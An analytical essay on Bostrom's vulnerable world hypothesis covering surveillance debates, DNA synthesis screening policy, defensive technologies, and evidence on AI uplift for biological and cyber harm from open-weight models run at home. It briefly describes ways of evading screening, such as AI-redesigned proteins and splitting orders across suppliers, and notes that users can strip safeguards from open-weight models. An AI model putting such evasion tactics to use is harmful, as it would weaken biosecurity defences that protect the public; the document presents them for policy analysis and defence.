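Citizens would also have to guess whether the threat was real. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that a government learns of a real secret threat and announces it without details. Suppose that in years without a real threat, there is a 5 per cent chance that it announces an invented one. Only about 17 per cent of such announcements would be about real threats.

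Independent scientists could examine the secret evidence and report their conclusion. If they endorsed 95 per cent of genuine claims and 10 per cent of false ones, about 66 per cent of the claims they endorsed would be genuine. But if there were 20 scientists and each had a 1 per cent chance of leaking the secret, the chance of a leak would be 18 per cent. The government can make its claim more believable by showing the evidence to more people, but each additional person raises the chance of a leak.

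The history of nuclear weapons is not encouraging. Carla Zoe Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, write that the threat of nuclear war led the United States to give the president alone the power to launch its weapons. Richard Nixon boasted that he could pick up the telephone and 70 million people would be dead in 25 minutes. Cremer and Kemp add that the same threat justified unprecedented secrecy, which weakened democratic control of the military without clearly doing much to stop the weapons from spreading. Bostrom's account of the Soviet bomb supports their doubts. Spies in the Manhattan Project helped the Soviet Union, but he thinks it would have built one within another year or two without them.

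The general case for surveillance does not need to be secret, though. Bostrom published his without describing any real black ball. Citizens could debate in calm times whether to build a standby system, who could activate it and when it must be switched off. They could require, for example, that any activation for secret reasons end after six months unless the government published its evidence. This would work for a short emergency, such as one that lasts until scientists develop a vaccine, but not for a recipe that has to stay secret forever, because the government could never give its reasons.

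### Whose security?

Even if citizens knew all the facts, they might disagree about who should act on them. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) ask whose power grows when governments treat the survival of humanity as a security problem. They draw on the theory of "securitization", which explains how leaders present something as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures seem legitimate.

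Hobson and Corry distinguish threats from risks. A threat, such as an approaching army, is direct and close, while a risk is a condition that might lead to harm in the future. If governments may use exceptional measures against risks as well, there is no obvious limit to what those measures can cover. Hobson and Corry consider Bostrom's paper the most dramatic example of where this can lead, because it concerns dangers from inventions that do not exist yet and discusses measures that would reach into every home.

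They also doubt that anyone can speak for humanity. Somebody has to decide what humanity needs protection from, and powerful states have often used violence in the name of humanity or civilization. They fear that in practice a "global security elite" would make these decisions and strengthen existing international hierarchies.

Some passages in Bostrom's paper support this suspicion. He accepts that a dominant superpower might do the job. He also writes that the disapproval of a very large majority "(and of power-weighted domestic stakeholders)" should decide what the system suppresses, which would make powerful people's disapproval count for more. He may mean only that no such system could survive their opposition, but people with little power have good reason to worry about the phrase.

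The danger could be real regardless of who would gain power from surveillance. A pathogen that could kill billions would also threaten people in weak countries, probably more so where hospitals are scarce. The objection is stronger as an argument about who should control surveillance. If people in every country have to live under it, a few rich countries should not be the only ones running it.

Cremer and Kemp make a similar argument about the researchers who study existential risk. They say the field relies on a "techno-utopian approach", which combines three beliefs: that people should explore becoming something more than human, that the best outcome has the greatest total well-being, and that effects on the distant future matter most. Few people hold all three. In a survey they cite, only 23.6 per cent of even philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader view that whether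 an act is right depends on its results. Cremer and Kemp think it is dangerous to let such an unrepresentative group decide which risks justify which policies, and they want the wider public to take part in the decision.

Cremer and Kemp also warn of a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments use an emergency to reassert their authority. For example, the United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died when leaders used more emergency powers, after allowing for the severity of the disaster. This is weak evidence that the powers caused deaths, because governments that handle disasters badly may also use such powers most.

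They describe Bostrom inaccurately when they write that he "argues for the need for extreme, ubiquitous surveillance". His claim is conditional, he lists many of the dangers himself and he gives no overall verdict. Their criticism of techno-utopian values has little bearing on Bostrom's paper. He sets his threshold at the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, which is a disaster on almost any moral view, and his argument does not depend on trillions of future lives. The criticism applies better to Huemer's argument, which starts with 100 trillion of them.

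Cremer and Kemp still have a point about how officials might use the paper. Bostrom published it in a policy journal and began with a list of policy implications. He ends by telling readers who can influence policing or global governance that fundamental changes in those areas may be the only way to get general protection. A minister who read only the beginning and end could easily miss his warnings.

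More public participation would not necessarily lead to less surveillance. Elected politicians passed the Patriot Act, and if Bostrom is right about the public's reaction, voters might demand mass detention after the loss of a few cities. If people chose the system calmly, after hearing the objections, that would be much better evidence that they could accept it. But voters in one country cannot consent for people in another, and a worldwide system would watch them all.

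## Can narrower controls and better defences do the job instead?

People who would never agree to wear a camera might accept air filters in classrooms or checks on who buys DNA. Bostrom recommends several such measures, but describes them as partial protection against a limited set of black balls. He doubts that they could replace the general capacity that surveillance and global governance would provide. Whether he is right depends on how much of the danger these measures cover, and for how long.

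### Changing the order of inventions

The principle of differential technological development, which Bostrom first stated in 2002, is that people should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Bostrom argues that the order in which technologies arrive matters even if every possible technology will eventually be invented. Ideally, a defence arrives before the weapon it protects against or, failing that, as soon as possible afterwards.

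Suppose a new weapon brings a 5 per cent chance of devastation each year until a defence exists. If the defence arrives 20 years after the weapon, the chance of devastation over those 20 years is 64 per cent. Delaying the weapon by five years and getting the defence five years sooner would cut the gap to 10 years and the chance to 40 per cent. Bostrom thinks a delay is worth something even if no defence is possible, because civilization may be getting better at handling such discoveries, and because many people would rather a catastrophe came after their own deaths.

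He advises researchers and funders not to work on biological weapons, or on forms of geoengineering that would let one person alter the climate. He says they should think twice before improving DNA synthesis machines, and should promote technologies that track outbreaks of disease or reveal secret weapons programmes.

Governments sometimes take a similar approach. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes Jay Bhattacharya, director of the US National Institutes of Health, who wrote that some categories of research are "too risky to pursue". One of his examples is dangerous gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a pathogen new abilities.

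### Which technologies are protective?

Differential technological development is hard to apply when people cannot agree on which technologies are protective. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, finds this reasonably clear for some existing technologies, such as fire-resistant building materials and safer aircraft. New technologies with long-run effects are much harder to classify. A shield against nuclear missiles looks defensive, but a country that has one may be more willing to strike first. An attacker can vaccinate his own side and then spread the disease. Bostrom warns against some kinds of geoengineering, while others see geoengineering as protection against climate change.

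Bostrom's 2002 list illustrates the difficulty. It included surveillance, which Nielsen expects to increase risk by default, and superintelligence, which he suspects few people would now include. He wonders whether these lists mainly reflect whichever danger people are discussing at the time. He has no solution, but he recommends that independent evaluators from different backgrounds keep reassessing each technology.

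These doubts matter a great deal when funding brain implants but very little when funding better protective clothing for nurses, so the principle can still guide decisions in clear cases. But it cannot provide general protection, because nobody will know to slow down a black ball that nobody foresees.

### A map of the urn

Milan Ćirković wants to make the list more complete. He complains that Bostrom treats invention as nearly random and tries to control the results, when it would make more sense to deal with the danger at its source. Ćirković proposes a "metatechnological map", like the technology trees in strategy games, which would show how each possible technology depends on others and what risks it carries. People could then locate the black balls and leave them in the urn.

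Ćirković compares the task to repairing a car. The owner sees thousands of parts and despairs, but a mechanic has a simplified picture of which groups of parts do what and which tend to fail. He thinks technology can always be mapped in this way, because engineers develop it in steps that they can explain. Some tools already exist. Exploratory engineering, for instance, studies which devices are compatible with known physics even if nobody can build them yet, and researchers in the aerospace industry have used mathematical methods to rank uncertain options.

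Ćirković anticipates the objection that the space of technologies is too complex to map. He replies that experts have often wrongly declared things impossible, as when Auguste Comte said that nobody would ever learn what distant stars are made of, and he puts the burden of proof on the sceptic. This reply is weak, because a few famous errors show only that such pessimism can be mistaken. The mechanic also learned his trade on cars that someone had designed and that had broken down before, whereas nobody has experience with the technologies that matter most to the map.

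Ćirković accepts that his proposed map could fall under what Bostrom calls risk assessment. Like any such assessment, a good map might show an attacker where to look, but even a rough one could help governments decide which materials and machines to control.

### Screening orders for DNA

The best-developed control of this kind is the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. A customer sends a company a text file of genetic code, and the company makes the molecule and posts it. This service is extremely useful in medicine and agriculture, but it may also let someone obtain the genetic material of a dangerous virus without a sample of it. Scientists demonstrated the problem in 2002 by synthesizing poliovirus. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes American screening since then as a series of reactions to events.

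In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, an executive at a synthetic DNA company, explains how companies screen orders. Software compares each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a sequence of concern, the company investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Many large companies follow a common protocol through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group. But screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it may win business from companies that screen.

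Tests have found serious gaps in screening. In a test reported in 2024, researchers including Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists reported in *Science* that AI programs could redesign harmful proteins so that screening software often failed to recognize them. After the developers updated the software, it caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work. The team did not make the proteins, so it could not say how many would have been harmful. The first test is more worrying, because the suppliers failed to catch material from a virus that scientists have known about for decades.

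A customer can also avoid suppliers by buying a benchtop synthesizer, a machine that makes DNA in the laboratory. Bostrom suggested in 2019 that a few closely monitored companies should provide DNA synthesis as a service, so that people could not buy their own machines.

### The law at the end of 2026

The United States has chosen a milder rule. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national policy that replaces a 2024 framework. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organization in Washington. The suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, with software that the National Institute of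 Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

The policy requires that the machines run only jobs that verified screening software has authorized. NIST will test the software and the suppliers by trying to get past them, whereas the old framework relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

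The main gap is that companies, private laboratories and individuals without federal money may still buy from anyone, and a lone attacker is unlikely to be federally funded. A future president could also revise the policy. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news article based on reporting by *Science*, quotes three biosecurity experts who welcomed the policy but had further doubts. Esvelt pointed out that an attacker might split an order into short pieces from several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy leaves out the many benchtop machines already in use, and that scientists can alter DNA without synthesizing it from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford was unsure that NIST would get enough money for the work.

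Bills in both chambers of Congress would go further. The Senate's version, which Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make gene synthesis companies screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* adds that it would apply to every company selling to American customers. In November NTI was still urging Congress to merge the Senate bill with its House counterpart and pass the result in 2027. Executives of American DNA manufacturers and the heads of several AI companies signed an open letter in June asking for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

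In October 2024, the British government published voluntary guidance asking suppliers to check orders and customers. The European Commission included screening duties in the Biotech Act it proposed in December 2025, which could not bind suppliers until the European Parliament and the member states adopted it. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American rules may spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign companies want access to American customers. That would not affect suppliers that serve only their own region.

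### How much could screening achieve?

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out targets for 2030 for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio. The funder wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants lax suppliers to be hard for attackers to identify, and DNA to be cheap and easy for ordinary customers to buy.

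If 80 per cent of suppliers screened orders and 90 per cent of those suppliers recognized a particular dangerous order, an attacker who picked a supplier at random would fail 72 per cent of the time. If he could keep trying without consequence, his chance of success would rise to 81 per cent after five attempts. If the first refusal led to a police visit, his chance would stay at 28 per cent. The American requirement to report flagged orders may therefore add as much protection as better screening software would.

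An attacker who gets the DNA still has to turn it into a working weapon, so screening with a 28 per cent failure rate could still be part of a good defence. Screening also intrudes on very few people, because it applies only to customers who order synthetic DNA, and only to their orders. But it protects against only one route to one kind of weapon. It would be useless against "easy nukes", and much weaker against a pathogen that someone could make from natural material.

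### Defences that need no suspects

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has made the protective half of Bostrom's principle more political. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he proposed "d/acc", short for defensive acceleration, though the "d" can also stand for decentralization, democracy or differential. He wants people to speed up technologies that make the world easier to defend, including vaccines, air filtration, secure software and tools for checking information. He prefers defences that people can use without relying on a central authority to decide who is dangerous, such as air filters, which remove a virus whether it came from a terrorist, a laboratory accident or a bat.

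This is an advantage over surveillance, which fails when the police cannot tell an attacker from an innocent person. But people can disagree widely about what counts as "defensive". Buterin includes encryption and other privacy tools, which protect citizens from thieves and governments but also hide a plotter's messages from the police. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he acknowledged that better defences might not be ready if superintelligent AI arrived soon, and also considered ways to slow it down.

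The evidence that such defences work is strongest for pandemics. In New Haven in the spring of 2020, Yale researchers measured the Covid virus in sewage and saw its level rise one to four days before hospital admissions did. But they already knew which virus to look for. To find an unknown one, a laboratory has to sequence the genetic material in a sample and notice something new, which is harder while few people are infected. Early warning is still very valuable. If infections double every three days and a response starts two weeks earlier, there are about one twenty-fifth as many infections to contain.

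There is also experimental evidence that disinfecting indoor air prevents infections. At a hospital in Lima, Rod Escombe and colleagues piped air from a ward of tuberculosis patients to guinea pigs. They reported in 2009 that 35 per cent of the animals breathing untreated air became infected, compared with 9.5 per cent when ultraviolet lamps were disinfecting the air in the ward. The reduction was large, but the guinea pigs breathed only air from the ward. People who work in a clean office can still catch a disease at home or on the bus, so the benefit for a whole city would be smaller.

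Vaccines have saved the most lives. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated in 2022 that Covid vaccines prevented nearly 20 million deaths in their first year of use. But they became available about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and a pathogen that could kill billions might spread too fast for that. Stockpiles can provide some protection in the meantime. The United States keeps enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population, which protects it against one known disease. Masks and respirators would help against almost any airborne disease. But stockpiles are easy to neglect. In March 2020 American officials said the national stockpile held only about 1 per cent of the masks needed for a severe pandemic.

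Several partial defences can together stop an epidemic that none of them could stop alone. Suppose each infected person infects three others. If cleaner air prevents 40 per cent of infections, masks prevent 30 per cent of the rest, and testing prevents 25 per cent of what remains, the average falls to 3 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.75, or about 0.95. Because each case then leads to less than one new case on average, the epidemic dies out. If each infected person would otherwise infect eight others, the same measures reduce the average only to about 2.5, and the epidemic continues to grow. An attacker might choose such a pathogen, or release it in many places at once.

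These defences are useful even if the vulnerable world hypothesis is false, because natural pandemics and laboratory accidents happen anyway. Gronvall similarly calls DNA screening one tool among many and asks for more spending on vaccines and hospitals. But these defences, like screening, do nothing about nuclear weapons.

### Guarding factories instead of people

The AI researcher Paul Christiano looked for a more general solution three years before Bostrom's paper appeared. In *Handling destructive technology*, Christiano (2016) concludes that solving the problem of keeping powerful AI under its designers' control is very valuable but only delays the need for global coordination, since some other destructive technology may follow. In a LessWrong discussion of the essay, also titled *Handling Destructive Technology*, he explains that a society with its "house in order" would be safe even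 if a simple technology could destroy the world, because nobody would build it. This is close to what Bostrom means by general protection.

But Christiano doubts that this has to involve watching everyone. He imagines a single agency with exclusive access to all technology invented after 1950. It would guard the factories, chemical plants and data centres, and use force to stop anyone from building rival ones. Since a parallel industry would need many people, the agency would have to monitor only groups of hundreds of criminals working together, which he says states already do. If a secret project needs 300 people and each has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it, it stays secret about 5 per cent of the time. With five people, it stays secret 95 per cent of the time. The method therefore works for weapons that require an industry, but not for those a few people could make in a kitchen.

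Christiano's readers were horrified. One wrote that even existential risk could not justify denying people basic liberties, and others asked who could remove such an agency or pointed to the medical progress that would be lost. Christiano answered that he had said people could *imagine* this arrangement, not that they should aim for it, and that 1950 was a stand-in for some future date. He compared the arrangement to state control of nuclear weapons, which few people consider a great loss of freedom. When a critic mentioned North Korea, Christiano agreed that the controls had stopped most countries, but not all, from getting nuclear weapons.

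He returned to the idea in a 2018 essay, *Surveil things, not people*. The agency would still have enormous power, and the worry about tyranny applies to it too. But counting the machines in a factory reveals much less about people's lives than putting a camera around every neck.

### Partial or general protection?

Bostrom can accept nearly all of this and still say that none of it applies to every technology. In 2002 he wrote that imperfect regulation may be enough for something like the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but that a single breach could be fatal with tiny machines that copy themselves in the wild. Nielsen thinks Bostrom is too dismissive of bans. He compares them to the locks on a house, which are worth having even though they will not stop a determined burglar. He also thinks public opposition has prevented or long delayed some kinds of nuclear technology despite their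 commercial potential.

Bostrom and those who favour narrower controls are partly talking about different dangers. A defence that stops nine attacks in ten is not good enough if the tenth can destroy a city, but it is still worth having. Bostrom recommends some partial measures himself, including background checks in some laboratories and licences for amateur biologists.

The disagreement is about whether to build a general surveillance system in addition to narrower measures, and the loss of liberty matters to that decision. DNA screening affects the people who order DNA, and air filters affect nobody's freedom. Licensing amateur biologists is more intrusive, but people can avoid it by choosing another hobby. If measures like these deal with most of the danger, universal surveillance would prevent less additional harm, and its own risks would weigh more heavily against it.

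How much danger narrower measures would leave depends on how much of it comes from weapons that people can already foresee. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a Type-1 catastrophe, and that narrower measures stop 80 per cent of the foreseeable kind and none of the rest. If nine-tenths of the danger is foreseeable, they reduce the chance to 2.8 per cent. A surveillance system that halved the remaining risk would reduce it by another 1.4 percentage points. If it also made lasting tyranny 2 percentage points more likely, the system would be worth having only if tyranny were less than 70 per cent as bad as the catastrophe. But if only a tenth of the danger is foreseeable, narrower measures leave a 9.2 per cent chance of catastrophe, and the same system would be worth having if tyranny were less than 2.3 times as bad.

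Defenders of narrower measures can point out that most of these measures address engineered pathogens, the danger with the best evidence behind it. Bostrom can reply that nobody in 1932 would have listed the nuclear chain reaction as a danger. Both points are right, and we can't tell from past inventions what share of future dangers will come as a surprise.

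## What harm can AI on a personal machine help someone do?

One foreseeable danger is that an AI model could help someone do harm he could not do alone. A company that runs the model on its own servers can refuse his requests, report him or close his account. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute published in July 2026, a developer who releases a model's weights permanently gives up these controls, because users can remove the safeguards and run copies that nobody monitors.

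The danger depends partly on how capable a model an ordinary computer can run, and partly on uplift, which is how much a tool raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task. Test scores do not measure uplift, and neither do the precautionary labels that companies give their own models.

### Fitting a model into memory

A language model consists mostly of a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Running a trained model is called inference. The computer keeps the parameters in fast memory and uses them to calculate one token (a word or piece of a word) after another. Developers often publish each parameter as a 16-bit number, or two bytes, so a model with 27 billion parameters needs 54 gigabytes (GB) of memory. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a powerful gaming card, has 24 GB.

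Compression makes such a model fit in the card's memory. A common method, quantization, rounds each parameter to the nearest of 16 levels, so that it takes up 4 bits instead of 16. The 27-billion-parameter model then needs about 13.5 GB, and the rest of the memory can hold the text the model is working on. The rounding makes the model slightly less accurate.

Some models also use only a small share of their parameters for each token. This makes them faster but does not save memory, because the next token may need different parameters. Intelligibberish (2026), an unsigned blog, listed models that an RTX 4090 could run at 4 bits in May 2026. A version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 that uses all of its 27 billion parameters for every token produced 30 to 40 tokens a second. Another version, which uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time, produced 100 to 120. Llama 4 Scout needed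 at least 55 GB and DeepSeek V4-Flash at least 33 GB, so neither fitted on the card. The blog's speeds are only a rough guide, but simple arithmetic confirms most of its claims about memory.

People who want to run larger models can buy more memory. The table compares three machines using scores from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, gives GPT-4 (released in March 2023) a score of 126 and GPT-5 (released in August 2025) a score of 150.

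| Machine | Memory | Price in 2025 | A model that fits | Memory needed at 4 bits | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming card (RTX 5090) | 32 GB | under $2,500 | Qwen 3.5, 35 billion parameters | 18 GB | 144.9 |
| High-memory desktop (Apple Mac Studio) | 512 GB | $9,499 | Qwen 3.5, 397 billion parameters | 199 GB | 146.1 |
| Small server with eight 96 GB cards | 768 GB | about $68,000 for the cards | Kimi K2.6, about a trillion parameters | 500 GB | 151.6 |

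Prices at the end of 2026 may well be higher, because a memory chip shortage began to raise hardware prices in late 2025. The scores are for versions that companies host online, so a compressed copy at home might do slightly worse. The difference between the gaming card and the desktop is well within the margin of error, but the server is clearly ahead of both. The best closed model in the same data, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 159.4.

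Someone who can't afford a server can rent one by the hour. The rental company will then usually have his payment details, which it would not have if he ran the model at home.

### How far behind are home computers?

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that since January the best open-weight models had lagged behind the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index. That is slightly wider than the gap of about three months in October 2025 (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

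The true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models?* compares open and closed models on 17 tests. Open models were four to six months behind on the nine tests with public questions, and eight to ten months behind on the eight with private questions. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, sometimes without meaning to. But the post also warns that testers often use outside companies to run open models, and some may run them badly, which would exaggerate the gap.

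Those estimates are for the best open models of any size, most of which are far too large for a gaming card. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a home computer with a single RTX 5090 could run models as good as the best closed ones of 6 to 12 months earlier, though the real lag might be somewhat longer because developers are more likely to optimize small models for particular tests. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its work on the subject, included no newer estimate for home computers.

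Epoch's other data provide a rough check. The smaller Qwen 3.5 model in the table came out in February 2026 with a score of 144.9. In Epoch AI's record of the closed frontier, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached 144.6 about 11 months earlier, at the end of March 2025. The rate of progress gives a similar lag. When the Qwen model came out, the best closed score was about 156.6, which is 11.7 points higher. The closed frontier had been rising by 14 points a year, so that gap equals 10 months of progress.

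Both results fall within the range Epoch gave in 2025, so its estimate still seems accurate. But both depend on one small model, whose true score could plausibly be from 141 to 151.

### When could a new capability run at home?

Epoch found that models that run on home computers lag 6 to 12 months behind the best closed models. That lag already includes the time that open models take to catch up, so adding the four-month lag of the best open models would count part of the delay twice.

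On this estimate, if only a closed model can do something in December 2026, a model running on a gaming card could do it sometime between June and December 2027. With the Qwen model's 11-month lag, the date would be November 2027.

A recent case suggests that these dates are too early for some skills. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing. A lag of 6 to 12 months would put the same ability on gaming cards between October 2026 and April 2027. But on 16 October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, which had the best hacking score of any open model, regardless of size, was six or seven months behind closed models, so it had only just reached their level of March or April. A model small enough to run on one gaming card was almost certainly weaker.

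In *The Desktop Frontier*, a talk for software engineers, Osman (2026) forecast that a model running on one RTX 5090 would match GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. GLM-5.2 is an open model released in June 2026, when it was already behind the best closed models. The forecast therefore implies December 2027 at the earliest. This is one practitioner's guess, but he was considering practical work as well as test scores, so for long and difficult tasks 2028 is at least as plausible as 2027.

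These dates apply to people with a gaming graphics card. Someone who can pay for the server in the table can run many of the best open models soon after their release, so they wait only as long as those models lag behind the best closed ones.

### Biology on a screen

The best AI models have outscored experts on some tests of biological knowledge. OpenAI's o3, a closed model from April 2025, outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organization that tests what AI systems can do. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025 says that the best models exceeded its baseline for PhD-level experts by up to 60 per cent on open-ended questions in biology and chemistry. They also did better than such experts at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments.

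These scores measure how well a model answers experts' questions. An amateur may not know what to ask, and may not notice when an answer is wrong. To measure uplift, researchers have to compare people who have the model with similar people who do not.

Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compares novices using AI models with novices using only the internet on eight sets of computer-based problems relevant to biological security. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts using the internet on three of the four sets for which Zhang's team had expert results. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices were not using them to their full potential.

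This is strong evidence that AI can supply knowledge, but it doesn't show that a novice could use it in a laboratory, where a person also needs practical skill and the ability to tell what has gone wrong.

### The laboratory trial

The best evidence about laboratory work comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to AI models as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

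The participants worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus in a fully equipped laboratory, and their only training was in safety rules and the general use of AI models. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

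The main outcome, which Hong and colleagues registered in advance, was completing the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). This difference is far too small to show that AI made people worse at the tasks. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

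Hong and colleagues had expected many more successes when they planned the trial, assuming that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group would finish. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey in which 77 people, including specialists in biosecurity and virology, predicted the results. The forecasts were 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting one that tripled them.

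Results for the separate tasks are more favourable to AI, whose users had higher success rates on four of the five. None of these differences was statistically significant when the researchers counted everyone who had enrolled. The largest difference was in growing human cells, which 68.8 per cent of the AI group and 55.3 per cent of the internet group managed. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7 and 62.5 per cent, a statistically significant difference. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

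Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 per cent range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of these steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached the step.

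That pattern matters because the trial lasted only eight weeks, and each participant had at most 156 hours in the laboratory. The five people in Bostrom's "moderately easy bio-doom" have a year, or about 10,000 hours between them if they work full time. If AI mainly helps people get through the early steps faster, its users might pull ahead in a longer trial, or they might get stuck at the same difficult step as everyone else.

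The models' mistakes partly explain the weak result. When participants had to choose DNA fragments and reagents, the models often gave them wrong sequences and materials. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but they were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, the AI users became less confident that AI was helping them, while the internet group became more confident that it would have helped.

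### What the trial leaves open

The trial supports Pinker's objection that people who want to cause mass death are rarely able to. In mid-2025, even the best closed models, without their biological filters, did not make many beginners competent virologists. A real attacker would also have had to find a laboratory and get materials past controls such as DNA screening, neither of which the trial included.

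But the models in the trial are now more than a year old. Epoch estimates that by the summer of 2026 a gaming card could run models about as good as the best ones tested. The results are therefore a fair guide to what home computers offered then, but not to what they will offer in 2027. There seems to be no published laboratory trial of this size with newer models.

There also seems to be no laboratory trial of uplift for people who already have biological training. They would be better at asking questions and spotting errors, and they are closer to the lone expert whom Rees fears. AI does help them write plans. In its 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic reported that PhD-level biologists planning a catastrophic biological scenario scored 0.64 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, though even the best plan was not fully workable.

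A later trial covered other weapons too. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, tested an unreleased model. They asked people with a little scientific education to write attack plans with or without the model, and experts graded the plans without knowing who had used it. The researchers confirmed a material uplift for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material, but not for chemical, biological or nuclear ones.

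This result is worrying because people did measurably better than they could with a search engine. But it concerns plans that nobody tried to carry out. The scenarios aimed at 100 or more casualties. An attack of that size would be terrible, but Bostrom's threshold for devastation is about ten million times higher. Unlike a pathogen, radioactive material does not multiply after its release.

### Developers' danger thresholds

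AI companies often describe their models in more alarming terms than these trials justify. Several have set thresholds at which a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI, for example, rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat.

Companies can treat a model as dangerous before they have shown that it is. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections against misuse for weapons. It said it had not determined whether the model had crossed the relevant threshold, but could no longer rule this out. Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

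In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 and the other models gave novices a modest benefit at most. This does not make Anthropic's decision a mistake, because the trial could not exclude a doubling of the success rate, and a company that waits for a large trial will get the result months after people have started using the model. But the label means that the company was unsure, so it isn't proof that the model could help a beginner make a weapon.

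Gupta and colleagues note that companies differ substantially in how they define and test the thresholds, so "below the threshold" may mean different things at different companies.

Open-weight models need a stricter test, because a developer has to consider what the model could do after someone deliberately retrains it. OpenAI ran such a test before releasing its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, the smaller of which fits on a gaming graphics card. Its researchers trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that it still did not reach OpenAI's "High" capability threshold in either. This is reassuring about those two models, but other companies have since released much more capable ones.

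### Hacking

A model can do much of the work of a cyberattack itself because the attack happens on computers, whereas in biology a person has to carry out the model's advice by hand. A test of a model working alone is therefore better evidence about real cyberattacks than a biology exam is about real biological attacks, although the test still doesn't compare people with and without the model.

AISI tests models' hacking ability in two ways. One is a set of 70 separate tasks, from puzzles for people with some technical background to problems that normally require ten years of experience. Each model gets five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2, the open model from June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, another open model, matched a closed model released five months before it.

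OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity when it released the model in February 2026, again as a precaution. Four months later, anyone with a large enough server could download a model that did about as well on these tasks.

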